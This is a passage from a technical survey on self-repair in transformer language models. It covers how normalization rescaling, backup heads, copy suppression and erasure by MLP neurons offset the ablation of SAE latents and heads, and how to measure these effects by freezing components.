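Nobody has published these two numbers for a large sample of latents, so the available estimates come from other units. Rushing and Nanda ablated an attention head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. Attention and the MLP run in parallel within each layer of this model, so only the final LayerNorm comes after that head. They ran the ablation on a million tokens of ordinary text and kept the 2% on which the head's direct effect was highest. The ratio $S/S'$ exceeded one on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

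This head was picked because it showed the effect well. Selecting tokens by direct effect probably raised the percentages too. When one head strongly promotes the correct token, other components probably promote it as well, which makes the cosine high. Zero-ablating another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head had been promoting the token.

The three kinds of ablation should differ less for a latent than for a head. A head writes something on every token, so resampling it replaces one vector with another, which restores some of the lost length. For a latent that rarely fires, mean and resample ablation nearly always amount to deletion, the case in which Rushing and Nanda saw the scale shrink most reliably. This is an untested inference from how latents behave, and it doesn't hold for latents that fire on a large share of tokens.

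The best-known figure for normalization's share is around 30%, which Rushing and Nanda found in many layers of most of their models. For each head, they subtracted the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLPs from the self-repair, and attributed the remainder to LayerNorm. They divided this remainder by the head's direct effect on each token, then clipped the percentages and averaged them over the top 2% of tokens, as described earlier.

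Clipping can change the average a lot. Two tokens with shares of −50% and +50% average to zero, but clipping turns the −50% into 0 and raises the average to 25%. Rushing and Nanda warn that the 30% figure shows that the effect exists but doesn't measure it precisely. They add that it could partly mean that the rescaling was larger than the head's whole direct effect in 30% of cases. The figure is a share of the direct effect, although parts of their paper describe it as a share of self-repair.

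A later measurement avoids both the clipping and the selection of tokens. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) computed the effect on the correct next token of subtracting each head of GPT-2 Small from the final stream, once with the clean scale and once with the scale recomputed. They used 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The two results differed by 49% of the average size of the recomputed effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. Because this figure averages absolute differences, it doesn't show how often the rescaling offset the loss and how often it added to it. Their formula also doesn't centre the logits, so some of the discrepancy may be a shift common to all tokens.

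### Why two audits from 2026 found less

Ahmad and colleagues found a much lower number. They altered one or two MLP neurons that carry a model's verdict on whether a statement is true, and measured how the contributions of later units to that verdict changed. If only the final scale had changed, each contribution would have been multiplied by the ratio of the clean scale to the new one. One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B contributed −2.86 before the intervention. At the strongest setting the ratio was 0.890, so rescaling alone would have changed its contribution by $(0.890 - 1) \times (-2.86)$, or +0.315. The actual change was +6.94, so rescaling explains at most 4.5% of it. That was the highest share among the twelve cases they tabulated, which covered three neurons in three models. In six of the twelve, rescaling predicted a change in the wrong direction. The neurons also went from opposing the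 verdict to supporting it, which rescaling can't cause because the ratio is positive.

Gong and colleagues tested whether normalization made the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small more important after ablation. They removed the three name movers and measured how much the effect of ablating each remaining head grew, then repeated the measurement with every LayerNorm's scale fixed at its clean value. With the scales fixed, the documented backups kept about 80% of their growth, which fell from 0.076 to 0.062 on a squared measure of the change in the output distribution. The average growth for non-backup heads dropped from about zero to −0.030. A random backup showed more growth than a random non-backup head 98.3% of the time, up from 94.1%, so rescaling had been adding noise to the comparison rather than creating the backups.

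These results are compatible with the 30%, because the three percentages are shares of different things. Rushing and Nanda compared the rescaling of the entire logit with the direct effect of the head they had removed. Ahmad and colleagues compared the rescaling of one responding neuron's contribution with the change in that contribution. Gong and colleagues measured how far the growth in a backup's importance depended on all the scales together. Normalization can account for much of the gap between total and direct effects but very little of the change in any one component's contribution. In the ledger, the ratio of 1.0153 added about 0.225 to the answer's logit, 45% of the latent's direct effect. If the backup head there had contributed 0.10 before the ablation and 0.30 after it, rescaling would account for $0.0153 \times 0.10$, or 0.0015, of the increase of 0.20, which is less than 1%.

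The audit by Ahmad and colleagues also used a different intervention, pushing each neuron towards its value on the opposite statement and, at the stronger settings, well past it. They therefore often inserted a larger vector than they removed, in which case the $a^2$ term dominates and the stream can grow. Zero-ablating a latent is a deletion, and they state that the audit doesn't carry over to deletions. They expect deletions to shrink the stream, and would still control for the scale there.

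### Freezing the scales

An experimenter can control for normalization by *freezing* it, which means holding each scale at its value from the unablated run. The final scale is the easiest to freeze. In a model with RMSNorm, multiplying the ablated logit by $S'/S$ undoes the change of scale without another forward pass. In the worked example, this changes the ablated logit from 14.72 to 14.50, which is the clean logit plus the direct effect. For Gemma 2, this multiplication has to come before the soft cap.

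$S'$ can be defined in two ways. The first is the scale of $r - f d$, which follows from $a$ and $c$ and reflects only the removal of the latent's own vector. The second is the scale in the ablated run, which also reflects changes in the later components' outputs. For example, a backup head that writes more may lengthen the stream and reduce the rescaling. The difference between the two scales measures the later components' effect on the scale.

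Every attention layer and MLP also normalizes its input, and in Gemma 2 its output. Removing a latent changes the scales of all later normalizations at its position, and at any other positions that attention carries the change to. When one of these scales shrinks, the next component receives the rest of the residual stream slightly enlarged, which can change where heads attend and which neurons fire. Freezing the final scale does not remove these effects.

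Gong and colleagues describe a procedure for the inner scales that would work equally well for latents:

1. Run the model without any ablation and record the scale of every normalization at every token position. For LayerNorm, record the mean it subtracts too.
2. Run the same prompt again using the recorded values. In their test this reproduced the original logits to within 0.001, a good enough tolerance for most single-latent effects.
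3. Ablate, and use the recorded values in place of new ones while the heads and MLPs recompute.

When they ran the third step with only the scales fixed, it ranked backups nearly as well as when they also fixed the means (97.8% versus 98.3%). For a latent, the total effect minus the effect with the final scale frozen is how much the final division offsets. Another run with all the scales frozen shows how much the inner ones contribute. The split between inner and final scales depends slightly on which the experimenter freezes first, because the two interact.

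Rescaling at inner normalization layers can either reduce or increase the damage from an ablation. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) zeroed four selected coordinates at the inputs to certain attention layers, with and without freezing the scale there. In a model with 340 million parameters, the average score on four tasks fell to 4.49% with ordinary normalization and to 15.23% with the scale frozen, so rescaling made the damage worse. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the average was 28.91% with ordinary normalization and 22.27% with the scale frozen, so rescaling reduced the damage. These coordinates are probably far larger than a typical latent's vector, and the scores are for whole tasks rather than logits. Still, the results are a reason to measure the sign of the effect in each model instead of assuming that normalization always repairs.

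### What freezing distorts

Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing LayerNorm, or avoiding zero ablation, to keep an ablated model closer to its normal operation. Freezing keeps the rest of the normalized vector exactly as it was, but it gives the vector a length that normalization would never have passed on to the next layer. This mismatch is small for one latent that changes the scale by 1% or 2%, and it grows when the experimenter removes many latents at once.

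A more serious problem arises when a latent affects the output through the normalization scale. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found neurons in GPT-2 that write almost entirely into directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. Their output increases the norm of the residual stream while adding little directly to any logit. Normalization then divides by a larger scale, which shrinks all the logits together and makes the model less confident.

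In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found SAE latents that appear to do the same. In an SAE on layer 25, the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, they looked for latents that read mainly from the ten directions to which the unembedding is least sensitive. Only 0.4% of the latents met their threshold, and three quarters of those were *dense*, firing on more than 10% of tokens. They then removed the information along each latent's decoder direction and measured the entropy of the output distribution, which is high when the model is uncertain. Some of these latents changed the entropy far more than 50 randomly chosen ones did. For the strongest pair, two latents with nearly opposite directions, ablation lowered the entropy, and freezing the RMSNorm scale removed much of this effect.

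For latents like these, the direct effect on any logit is close to zero. Their real contribution is the effect through the scale, which is not offsetting any loss. Measuring only with frozen scales would therefore suggest that the latent did almost nothing. Reports should always give the ordinary total effect next to the frozen one, and when the direct effect is near zero, a difference between them is not evidence of self-repair. However, Sun and colleagues found that some latents in these directions barely affected the entropy, so not all of them regulate confidence.

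### Models without LayerNorm

Another way to remove this channel is to use a model without LayerNorm. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) showed that GPT-2 Small can work without LayerNorm after further training on 500 million tokens. Baroni and colleagues extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the scale in each LayerNorm with its average over many tokens, which left only a fixed linear operation. Replacing all the scales at once breaks the model beyond repair, so they replaced them one at a time and trained the model between replacements. On text similar to the training data, the finished models' loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparable model with LayerNorm.

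In such a model, $S/S'$ is always one. The 49% discrepancy that Baroni and colleagues measured between the two versions of a head's direct effect fell to exactly zero. Any gap between the total and direct effects of ablating a latent there must therefore come from heads and MLPs. Unlike a model with frozen scales, this one has also learned to work with inputs of varying norm.

No one appears to have run this experiment. Baroni and colleagues tested attribution methods, attention to the first token and confidence neurons, but not self-repair. A fair comparison would need new SAEs for the altered model and for a control that received the same fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorm. The control matters because fine-tuning itself has effects. In the control version of GPT-2 Small, for example, the discrepancy between the two direct effects was 58% rather than 49%.

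The results would not automatically transfer to the original model either. Ablating the three strongest confidence neurons raised the loss in GPT-2 Medium, but the same ablation made no difference in the version without LayerNorm. That version was also overconfident, with an average output entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86. The largest model had an average loss of 130 on one unfiltered dataset because it failed badly on very few sequences, so averages over ablations would need checking for outliers.

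So far this work covers GPT-2, but most of the SAE studies described here use Gemma 2. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) develops a smoother method for both RMSNorm and LayerNorm, in which a gate gradually changes each normalization into a fixed linear map. Until someone applies such a method to a model with good SAEs, freezing the normalization scales remains the practical control for latents.

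## Finding the later attention heads and MLP neurons that respond

Once the experimenter freezes the final normalization scale, any remaining gap between a latent's total and direct effects must come from later attention heads and MLPs. To find out which ones, the experimenter can compare each one's contribution to the logit before and after the ablation, or freeze them at their clean outputs and see how much of the recovery disappears. Researchers developed both procedures by ablating heads and whole layers, and the procedures work the same way for a latent. Their findings about which components respond may not carry over as easily, since nobody appears to have published a systematic search for the components that compensate for single latents.

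### Comparing contributions before and after the ablation

The final residual stream is a sum, so the change in a logit is a sum too. Suppose the experimenter ablates a latent at the answer position, and a later component $j$ writes the vector $o_j$ there in the clean run and $o'_j$ in the ablated run. With the final scale held at $S$,

$$\text{TE} = \text{DE} + \sum_j \Delta_j, \qquad \Delta_j = \frac{w \cdot (o'_j - o_j)}{S}$$

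Each $\Delta_j$ is the change in what one component adds directly to the logit. It should be exactly zero for components before the latent, which is a useful check on the code. An MLP's output is a sum of one vector per neuron (plus a constant), so the same dot product gives a $\Delta$ for every neuron. For Gemma 2, the experimenter has to divide each head's or neuron's vector by the output norm's scale from the same run.

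For the invented ablation in the earlier ledger, the comparison might look like this.

| Source | Clean run | Ablated run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latent's own vector | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| A head that reads the latent | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| A backup head | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| An MLP that opposes the answer | −0.40 | −0.15 | +0.25 |
| **Total** | | | **−0.35** |

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) defines each component's share of self-repair as $\Delta_j$ divided by the sum of all the later changes. In the table that sum is only 0.15, so the backup head's share is 133%, the MLP's is 167%, and that of the head that reads the latent is −200%. Shares are easy to interpret when nearly all the changes have the same sign, but the raw changes are safer for a latent with a large mediated contribution.

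McGrath and colleagues ran the comparison on 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated each attention layer and MLP of their 32-layer Chinchilla model in turn, replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts, and summed the changes in all later layers. In their examples, few attention layers responded. After they ablated attention layer 18, for instance, attention layer 20 contributed more and the other attention layers hardly changed.

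Across all the prompts, a straight line relating an ablated attention layer's direct effect to the summed response to its ablation fitted best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. That figure measures how predictable the response was. The slope measures how much of the lost effect was restored, and it was below one at every layer past 13, consistent with the 70% recovery in the middle layers. Attention supplied more of the response when the ablated layer was early, while at layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLPs lowering the answer's logit less than they did without the ablation.

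The response looks much less regular for single heads, although Rushing and Nanda had suspected that ablating a whole layer was too drastic and that smaller ablations would give cleaner results. In Pythia-410M they plotted four hand-picked heads on 5,000 tokens each. Later components seemed to repair two of the heads on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Another head had large direct effects on some tokens, but these effects barely predicted how far the logit moved when the head was ablated. On some tokens the later components overcompensated, and the correct token's logit rose. A latent is smaller still than a head, so an average over tokens could easily hide a response that is strong on a few of them.

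Gong and colleagues tested how well a version of this comparison finds the right components, using the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small. They ranked heads by how much their direct contribution to the logit difference changed when the name movers were removed. A documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 97.1% of the time. The test is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues had found the backups in much the same way.

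The comparison can also miss early components that respond to the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues point out that reading a component's contribution through the unembedding becomes less reliable further from the output, and they think this is why researchers have found compensating components only in late layers. An early head might respond by writing something that a later head uses. The early head's own $\Delta$ could then be zero, and the comparison would attribute the whole effect to the later head.

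### Freezing later components

Freezing can find a later component that responds to the ablation. The experimenter stores every later component's output from the clean run, ablates the latent, and records the logit. The experimenter then repeats the ablation with one component's output fixed at its stored value while everything else recomputes. If the logit falls further, the recovery depended on that component's response, including its effects on the components after it.

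Freezing a component preserves its original contribution and removes only its response to the ablation, whereas ablating the component would remove both. Gong and colleagues froze the heads they had found to confirm that those heads produced the repair in GPT-2 Small.

A latent in the stream entering layer 8 of GPT-2 Small has 48 heads and four MLPs after it, so freezing them one at a time takes a manageable 52 extra passes per prompt. Those MLPs contain 12,288 neurons, too many to freeze individually on a large set of prompts, but the before-and-after comparison can supply a shortlist. The weights can also help. For MLP neurons and other single directions, Ahmad and colleagues found that a later direction tended to respond more strongly when its input weights aligned better with the vector that the altered neuron writes. The rank correlations were between 0.55 and 0.82 in four models. They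 did not test any latents, but a latent's decoder direction could take the place of that vector.

Results from freezing don't have to add up, because freezing is also an intervention and other components may compensate for it. For example, freezing the backup head in the table at 0.10 removes 0.20 of recovery. But if the opposing MLP responds to how strongly the stream favours the answer, its opposition may weaken a little more, say to −0.10. The logit change is then −0.50 instead of −0.55, and the backup head appears to account for only 0.15.

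It therefore also helps to run the reverse test, which freezes every later component except one. The free component then responds only to the missing latent, not to changes in other components. A head that changes in the full ablation but not in this test must be reacting to some other component.

An experimenter can also freeze a head's attention pattern at its clean values while recomputing the vectors it reads. This shows whether the head responded by attending to different positions or by copying different information from the same positions.

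### Heads that take over and heads that relax

McDougall and colleagues worked out how the later heads in GPT-2 Small respond when the name movers stop writing the correct name. A head's attention is computed by comparing a *query* vector from its own position with a *key* vector from that position and each earlier one. The name movers' output enters the queries of later heads and makes the backup heads attend less to the name that the name movers have copied. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend more to that name and copy it.

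Most backup heads respond mainly to changes in the name movers' output that lie outside the correct name's unembedding direction, rather than to the missing answer itself. McDougall and colleagues split the change in that output into the part along the unembedding direction and the rest, then edited these parts into the later heads' queries with LayerNorm frozen. Leaving out the unembedding part made little difference for most backup heads.

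This is about as close as the work on heads comes to ablating a latent, and it suggests that heads and latents may behave differently. If a latent's decoder direction is nearly the answer's unembedding direction, ablating it removes only the part that these backup heads mostly ignore, so they might not respond at all, even on a prompt where ablating a whole name mover would make them take over. Another latent could carry the information that does suppress them. Both possibilities are inferences from one task in a small model, but an experimenter with SAEs for GPT-2 Small could test them.

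Another kind of head lowers the answer's logit, and lowers it less when earlier components predict the answer less strongly. The main example is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, which performs what McDougall and colleagues call *copy suppression*. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love", which is already in the text. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence on ordinary web text.

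Ablating whatever was predicting the repeated word leaves the head with less to suppress, so part of the lost logit comes back. In the task with two names, this head and a similar one in layer 11 supplied 39% of the later heads' combined response to the loss of name movers. Conversely, when the layer-10 head is ablated, the prediction it would have lowered stays high, so the layer-11 head suppresses it more. Later components may therefore also compensate for ablating a latent that lowers a token's logit.

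Unlike the backup heads, copy-suppression heads respond at least partly to the unembedding direction. McDougall and colleagues fed each vocabulary token's unembedding vector into the layer-10 head's query, one at a time, and for 95.72% of tokens the head gave that same token the highest attention score. This makes copy suppression a plausible response to the ablations by Cho and colleagues, because their latents fire on a token and mostly promote the same token, so the context always contains a copy for a suppressing head to attend to. McDougall and colleagues saw copy suppression in GPT-2 and, more weakly, in Pythia models. Whether it explains any of the small effects that Cho and colleagues measured is an open question.

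### MLP neurons that stop erasing

Erasure in MLPs works in a similar way. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head that adds $x$ to a logit and a later component that reads the head's output and adds $-0.7x$. The head's direct effect is $x$, but ablating it lowers the logit by only $0.3x$, because the $-0.7x$ disappears too. They call this disappearance *anti-erasure*. It happens only if the head's output causes the later component's response. If an earlier component drives both of them instead, ablating the head leaves the $-0.7x$ in place.

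McGrath and colleagues had seen erasure in whole MLPs, and Rushing and Nanda traced it to individual neurons. They ablated a head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where that MLP repaired the most. On each token, the neuron with the largest repair had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and it lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP as a whole was nearly always raising that logit. An experimenter who measured only whole layers would have seen the MLP raise the logit more after the ablation, and would have missed the erasure in individual neurons.

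A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. This result calls for some caution, because the largest of 11,008 changes would be positive even if the neurons were responding at random. Rushing and Nanda suspect that roughly 40% of the neurons in the last layer change by small amounts that largely cancel out, so the top few can add up to more than the whole layer's repair.

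The responsible neurons also differ between prompts. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens. For a latent, the usual way to guard against chance findings is to pick the neurons on some prompts and test them on others. The two sets would need to contain similar prompts, or real anti-erasure neurons could fail the test.

### Attention that shifts to other positions

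A head can also compensate without any change in its output. The softmax function turns a head's attention scores into weights that sum to one, so when one position loses weight, the others gain it. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. A head puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions that hold the values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Ablating the first score moves all the weight to the second position, and the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only if the first two scores are both ablated.

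The same thing hides the score from methods that use gradients. Write $s_k$ for the weight on position $k$, and $g_k$ for how fast the logit rises with that weight. Edin and colleagues show that the logit's slope with respect to the score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{logit}}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Raising one attention score takes weight from the other positions. If all the positions with much weight support the answer equally, the differences $g_j - g_k$ between them are zero and the slope is close to zero, even if the answer depends heavily on those positions together.

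Edin and colleagues found this pattern in every input they checked, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. The counts depend on thresholds they chose to make the cases countable. They ablated attention scores, not latents, but a latent can raise a score by contributing to the key at its own position. For example, if a name appears twice in a prompt and a latent helps a later head attend to the first mention, ablating the latent may just move the head's attention to the second.

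Neither procedure would detect this. The head's output is the same in both runs, so its $\Delta$ is zero and freezing it changes nothing. The latent would appear to have no mediated contribution through that head. The remedy for normalization could also work here, since the softmax also divides by a sum that changes with the ablation. Holding that sum at its clean value lets one position lose weight without the others gaining any. In the example, the output would then fall to 0.5, so the shift in attention had restored 0.5.

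### Adjacent layers that partly cancel each other

All these responses came from experiments that removed something. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in models running normally. They recorded the vector each layer adds to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens and compared these vectors across layers. If layers only built on each other's outputs, the cosine between two such vectors should be zero or positive. For neighbouring layers it averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. Vectors from neighbouring layers on unrelated tokens had an average cosine near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

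The pattern appeared in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2) and was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. OLMo 7B learned it during training, since it was absent 5% of the way through and visible by 21%.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether one layer causes the next one's opposition by scaling the first layer's output up or down before passing it to the next layer. The opposition changed almost in proportion. When they removed the first layer's output entirely, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, as if replacing it. This effect was strongest in early layers. They caution that such a large change puts the model in a state it never reaches normally, and that this replacement may have a separate cause.

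GPT-2 and Phi don't show the pattern of adjacent-layer correction. Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads in GPT-2 Small, so backup heads and adjacent-layer correction can't be the same mechanism. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout in GPT-2 and Phi may explain why these models don't show the pattern. If so, dropout prevents adjacent-layer correction, whereas Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout causes backup heads.

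Many of the latents in this literature come from Gemma 2, which belongs to a model family that does have the pattern. Patrawala and colleagues argue that some SAE latents may therefore represent content that the next layer will remove, but they didn't test this by ablating latents. Also, a residual-stream SAE reconstructs the sum of everything written to the stream so far, so only some of its latents will reflect what the latest layer wrote.

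### Passing a decoder direction through the next layer

Whether the next layer opposes a particular latent is easy to check. Let $F(x)$ be what that layer adds at the answer position when the stream there is $x$, and let $J$ be its Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that describes how $F$ responds to small changes in $x$. Ablating the latent changes the layer's input by $-f d$, so its output changes by about $-f J d$. The stream after the layer is then short by

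$$f\,(d + J d)$$

instead of $f d$. Two numbers summarise the response:

$$\kappa = \frac{d \cdot J d}{d \cdot d}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{next}} \approx -\frac{f\,(w \cdot J d)}{S}$$

$\kappa$ measures how the layer responds along the latent's own direction. At −1, the layer writes an equal and opposite amount to the latent's contribution, so ablating the latent leaves no lasting gap in that direction. At zero, the layer adds nothing along that direction, and at positive values it adds to the latent's contribution.

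The layer can also write in directions other than $d$, so $\Delta_{\text{next}}$ measures the effect on the answer separately. In the earlier example, a latent with an activation of 20 and $S = 30$ had a direct effect of −0.5. If $w \cdot J d$ is −0.45, the next layer restores 0.30 of the 0.5 lost.

Patrawala and colleagues used the Jacobian to find which directions the next layer cancels in Llama 3.1 8B. They computed the eigenvectors of the symmetric part of $J$, which gives the same $\kappa$ as $J$ for any direction, and picked the fifty along which the preceding layer had written the most. In pairs of layers with the cancelling pattern, the eigenvalues clustered around −1, with a smaller cluster around 0.5, while pairs without the pattern had a single peak at zero. In the cancelling pairs, the next layer therefore cancels some directions almost completely and strengthens others, rather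 than shrinking everything by the same fraction. The fifty directions may cover as little as 15% of the preceding layer's output, and a latent's decoder direction will usually mix several of them, so its $\kappa$ could fall anywhere between the two clusters.

Computing $J d$ takes one Jacobian-vector product, which most machine-learning libraries support, and doesn't require the full matrix. The approximation is accurate only for small edits. Patrawala and colleagues measured an error of about 5% when they changed the preceding layer's contribution by less than a tenth. For a strongly active latent, running the layer on $x - f d$ and subtracting $F(x)$ is safer because it gives the exact response. If the two results differ greatly, the layer responds differently to a full ablation than to a slight weakening. Applying $d + Jd$ layer after layer extends the calculation to the end of the model,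 but it will miss any backup that activates only once most of the latent is gone.

### Recovery in later latents

The measurements so far track recovery in a logit. McGrath and colleagues left open whether later components also restore information for further processing, and SAEs at later layers offer a way to test this. The experimenter encodes the stream at a later layer in the clean and ablated runs and compares each latent's *pre-activation*, the number the encoder computes before it sets small or negative values to zero. The pre-activation is better than the activation here because it still changes when the latent is off.

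A drop alone says little, just as it does for a logit. The experimenter also needs to know how far the pre-activation would have fallen if nothing in between had responded. For a later latent $m$ whose encoder reads the stream through the vector $e_m$, that is

$$-f\,(e_m \cdot d)$$

This serves as the direct effect. If it predicts a fall of 8 and the pre-activation falls by only 3, the layers in between have restored a net 5. As with logits, the ablation can also remove support that the latent provided through those layers, which hides some of the restoration. Repeating the comparison at several layers would show where recovery happens. It would also help to check for latents that were inactive in the clean run but become active after the ablation, and for changes in the reconstruction error, which could contain recovered information that the SAE's latents don't capture.

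No study among those described here has measured recovery this way, but the tools for it exist. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built graphs of how units in one layer affect units in later ones. Their units come from cross-layer transcoders, which replace the model's MLPs. For a unit with one decoder direction, the strength of a connection to a later unit is

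$$A = f\; d^{\top} J_{\text{frozen}}\; e_m$$

Here $J_{\text{frozen}}$ describes how a change in the residual stream propagates to the later unit's layer when attention patterns, normalization scales and MLP outputs are held at their clean values. This refines the simple prediction above by including what attention heads copy from one position to another.

Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by perturbing units and observing whether later units changed as predicted. The changes generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations. Compensation or transcoder errors could have caused these deviations, and the experiments were not designed to distinguish between the two.

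Because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they leave out every response in which a head attends somewhere new, including backup heads and copy suppression. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but the graph gives the word "National" hardly any influence. They suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where heads attend. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added an account of the attention patterns themselves. In a self-repair experiment, one could ablate a latent with the patterns held fixed and again with them free. The difference in a later latent's pre-activation would be the part of its response that depends on where heads attend.

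### Why models compensate at all

Compensation is puzzling because no model in normal use has a latent or a head removed. McGrath and colleagues note that protecting against such removal looks like a waste of parameters. They ruled out dropout as a necessary cause. They conjecture, though nobody has yet confirmed it, that training might occasionally break a component by accident, which would favour networks that can compensate.

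Rushing and Nanda offer another explanation, *iterative inference*. On this view, each layer refines a draft answer in the residual stream to reduce its remaining error. Several heads can do the same job, and the first one reached while the job is still undone does it and signals that it is complete. Ablating that head leaves the job for the next capable head. Self-repair would then be a by-product of how the model normally works.

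They have some evidence for this. On general text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names without any ablation. In the two-name task, they also start copying names when they receive the stream that the name movers normally read, before the name movers have written to it. When Rushing and Nanda fed one head in GPT-2 Medium a scaled-up copy of its own output, the head contributed less to the answer, as expected if that output signalled that the work was done. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small set of mostly early-layer components can reproduce the most likely part of a model's output distribution. This fits the idea of an early draft, although it doesn't show that later layers would correct a damaged one.

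Other observations count against iterative inference as a general account. Some heads contribute *more* when they receive their own output. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that certain basic heads are not repaired, such as those that attend to the previous token or continue a repeated sequence. Some computations also need several heads in a fixed order, so a later layer can't easily restart them.

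Copy suppression doesn't need such an explanation, because it is useful in the intact model. For the prompt "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", it lowers the logit for a third "Adobe" and helps the model predict "passwords".

McDougall and colleagues also report that removing the layer-10 head's direct effect changed GPT-2 Small from overconfident overall to underconfident. This is hard to reconcile with their other measurements, in which the same head reduces overconfidence. They have firmer evidence from the completions where the head lowers the model's loss the most. Of those they sampled, 80% were cases of copy suppression.

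Ahmad and colleagues describe counterweights that would likewise be active before any ablation, and they apply this account to compensation in general. Rushing and Nanda are more doubtful that one explanation covers every case. Normalization produces some of the repair through arithmetic alone, so they suspect that other instances may also be side effects of putting the model in a state that no input would produce.

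Ablating single latents could help decide between these explanations, because it removes one piece of information and leaves the rest of a head's output in place. If iterative inference is right, ablating a latent that carries the answer should make a later head take over only if the signal that the task is complete also disappears. Ablating a latent that signals that the task is needed should make no later head take over, because nothing would signal a task to perform. If later components instead constantly oppose what earlier ones write, their response should depend on how strongly they read the ablated direction, regardless of what that direction represents.

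## Varying the strength of the ablation

When an experimenter removes a latent, a later component may take over its function or stop opposing its effect. The component's contribution rises in both cases, so a full ablation can't distinguish them. Measurements at intermediate strengths can help. Researchers have recently made such measurements for attention heads, MLP neurons and other fixed directions in the weights, but none of the studies described here has made them for SAE latents.

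### Two functions that one ablation cannot separate

The two toy models from McGrath and colleagues, mentioned earlier, have a simple mathematical form. An input $u$ sets a component $x$ to the value $u$, and the output is

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

where $f$ is the later component's contribution. They asked which functions would leave $y$ unchanged when an experimenter sets $x$ to zero, and gave two:

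$$f = -x \quad \text{(erasure)}, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad \text{(self-repair)}$$

The output is zero before and after the ablation under erasure, and $u$ both times under self-repair. In both cases the later component's contribution rises by $u$, from $-u$ to 0 under erasure and from 0 to $u$ under self-repair.

Suppose the experimenter now weakens $x$ to a fraction $s$ of its normal value. The table uses $u = 1$ and adds a third function, $f = u - x$, which represents a backup that supplies exactly what is missing.

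| Fraction $s$ that remains | Erasure | Self-repair by a switch | Proportional backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The switch turns on as soon as $x$ departs from $u$, so at half strength the output overshoots to 1.5. A real switch would more plausibly turn on at some threshold further below $u$. Wherever the threshold lies, intermediate strengths distinguish a switch from the other two functions. Erasure and the proportional backup follow parallel lines one unit apart, so only the contribution in the intact model distinguishes them from each other.

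McGrath and colleagues described the compensation they measured in Chinchilla as approximately linear across prompts, meaning that the response to removing a whole layer was larger on prompts where the layer's direct effect was larger. A switch that supplies $u$ on every prompt would produce the same pattern, so their result doesn't show what happens when a layer is ablated at half strength.

### Removing a latent in steps

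To run the graded test on a latent, the experimenter multiplies its activation by several values of $s$ between 1 and 0:

$$x' = x - (1 - s)\, f d$$

Here $x$ is again the model's activation vector and $f$ is the latent's activation. At each step the experimenter records what every later head and neuron adds to the answer's logit, with the final normalization scale frozen. The latent's own direct contribution then shrinks in exact proportion to $s$, so any nonlinearity in the total effect comes from later components. At $s = 0.5$, a component that responds proportionally has made half of its full change, while a backup with a low threshold has made little or none of its change.

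A small first step is especially useful because it keeps the model close to its normal operation. In the invented ledger, the full ablation lowered the answer's logit by 0.35 at the clean scale. Suppose removing a tenth of the latent lowered it by 0.045. If the responses were proportional, the full ablation would lower it by 0.45, which is 0.10 more than it actually did. That difference would have to come from backups that respond more strongly to large removals or from lost support that levels off, and the plots for individual components would show which.

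Plots should show individual prompts as well as averages. If a head switches on abruptly, but at a different ablation strength on each prompt, its average contribution can rise in a straight line.

Gong and colleagues scaled down the outputs of the three name mover heads in GPT-2 Small together, to varying degrees. They measured the size of the eight documented backup heads' outputs relative to the intact model, and how much further the logit difference fell when they also ablated a backup.

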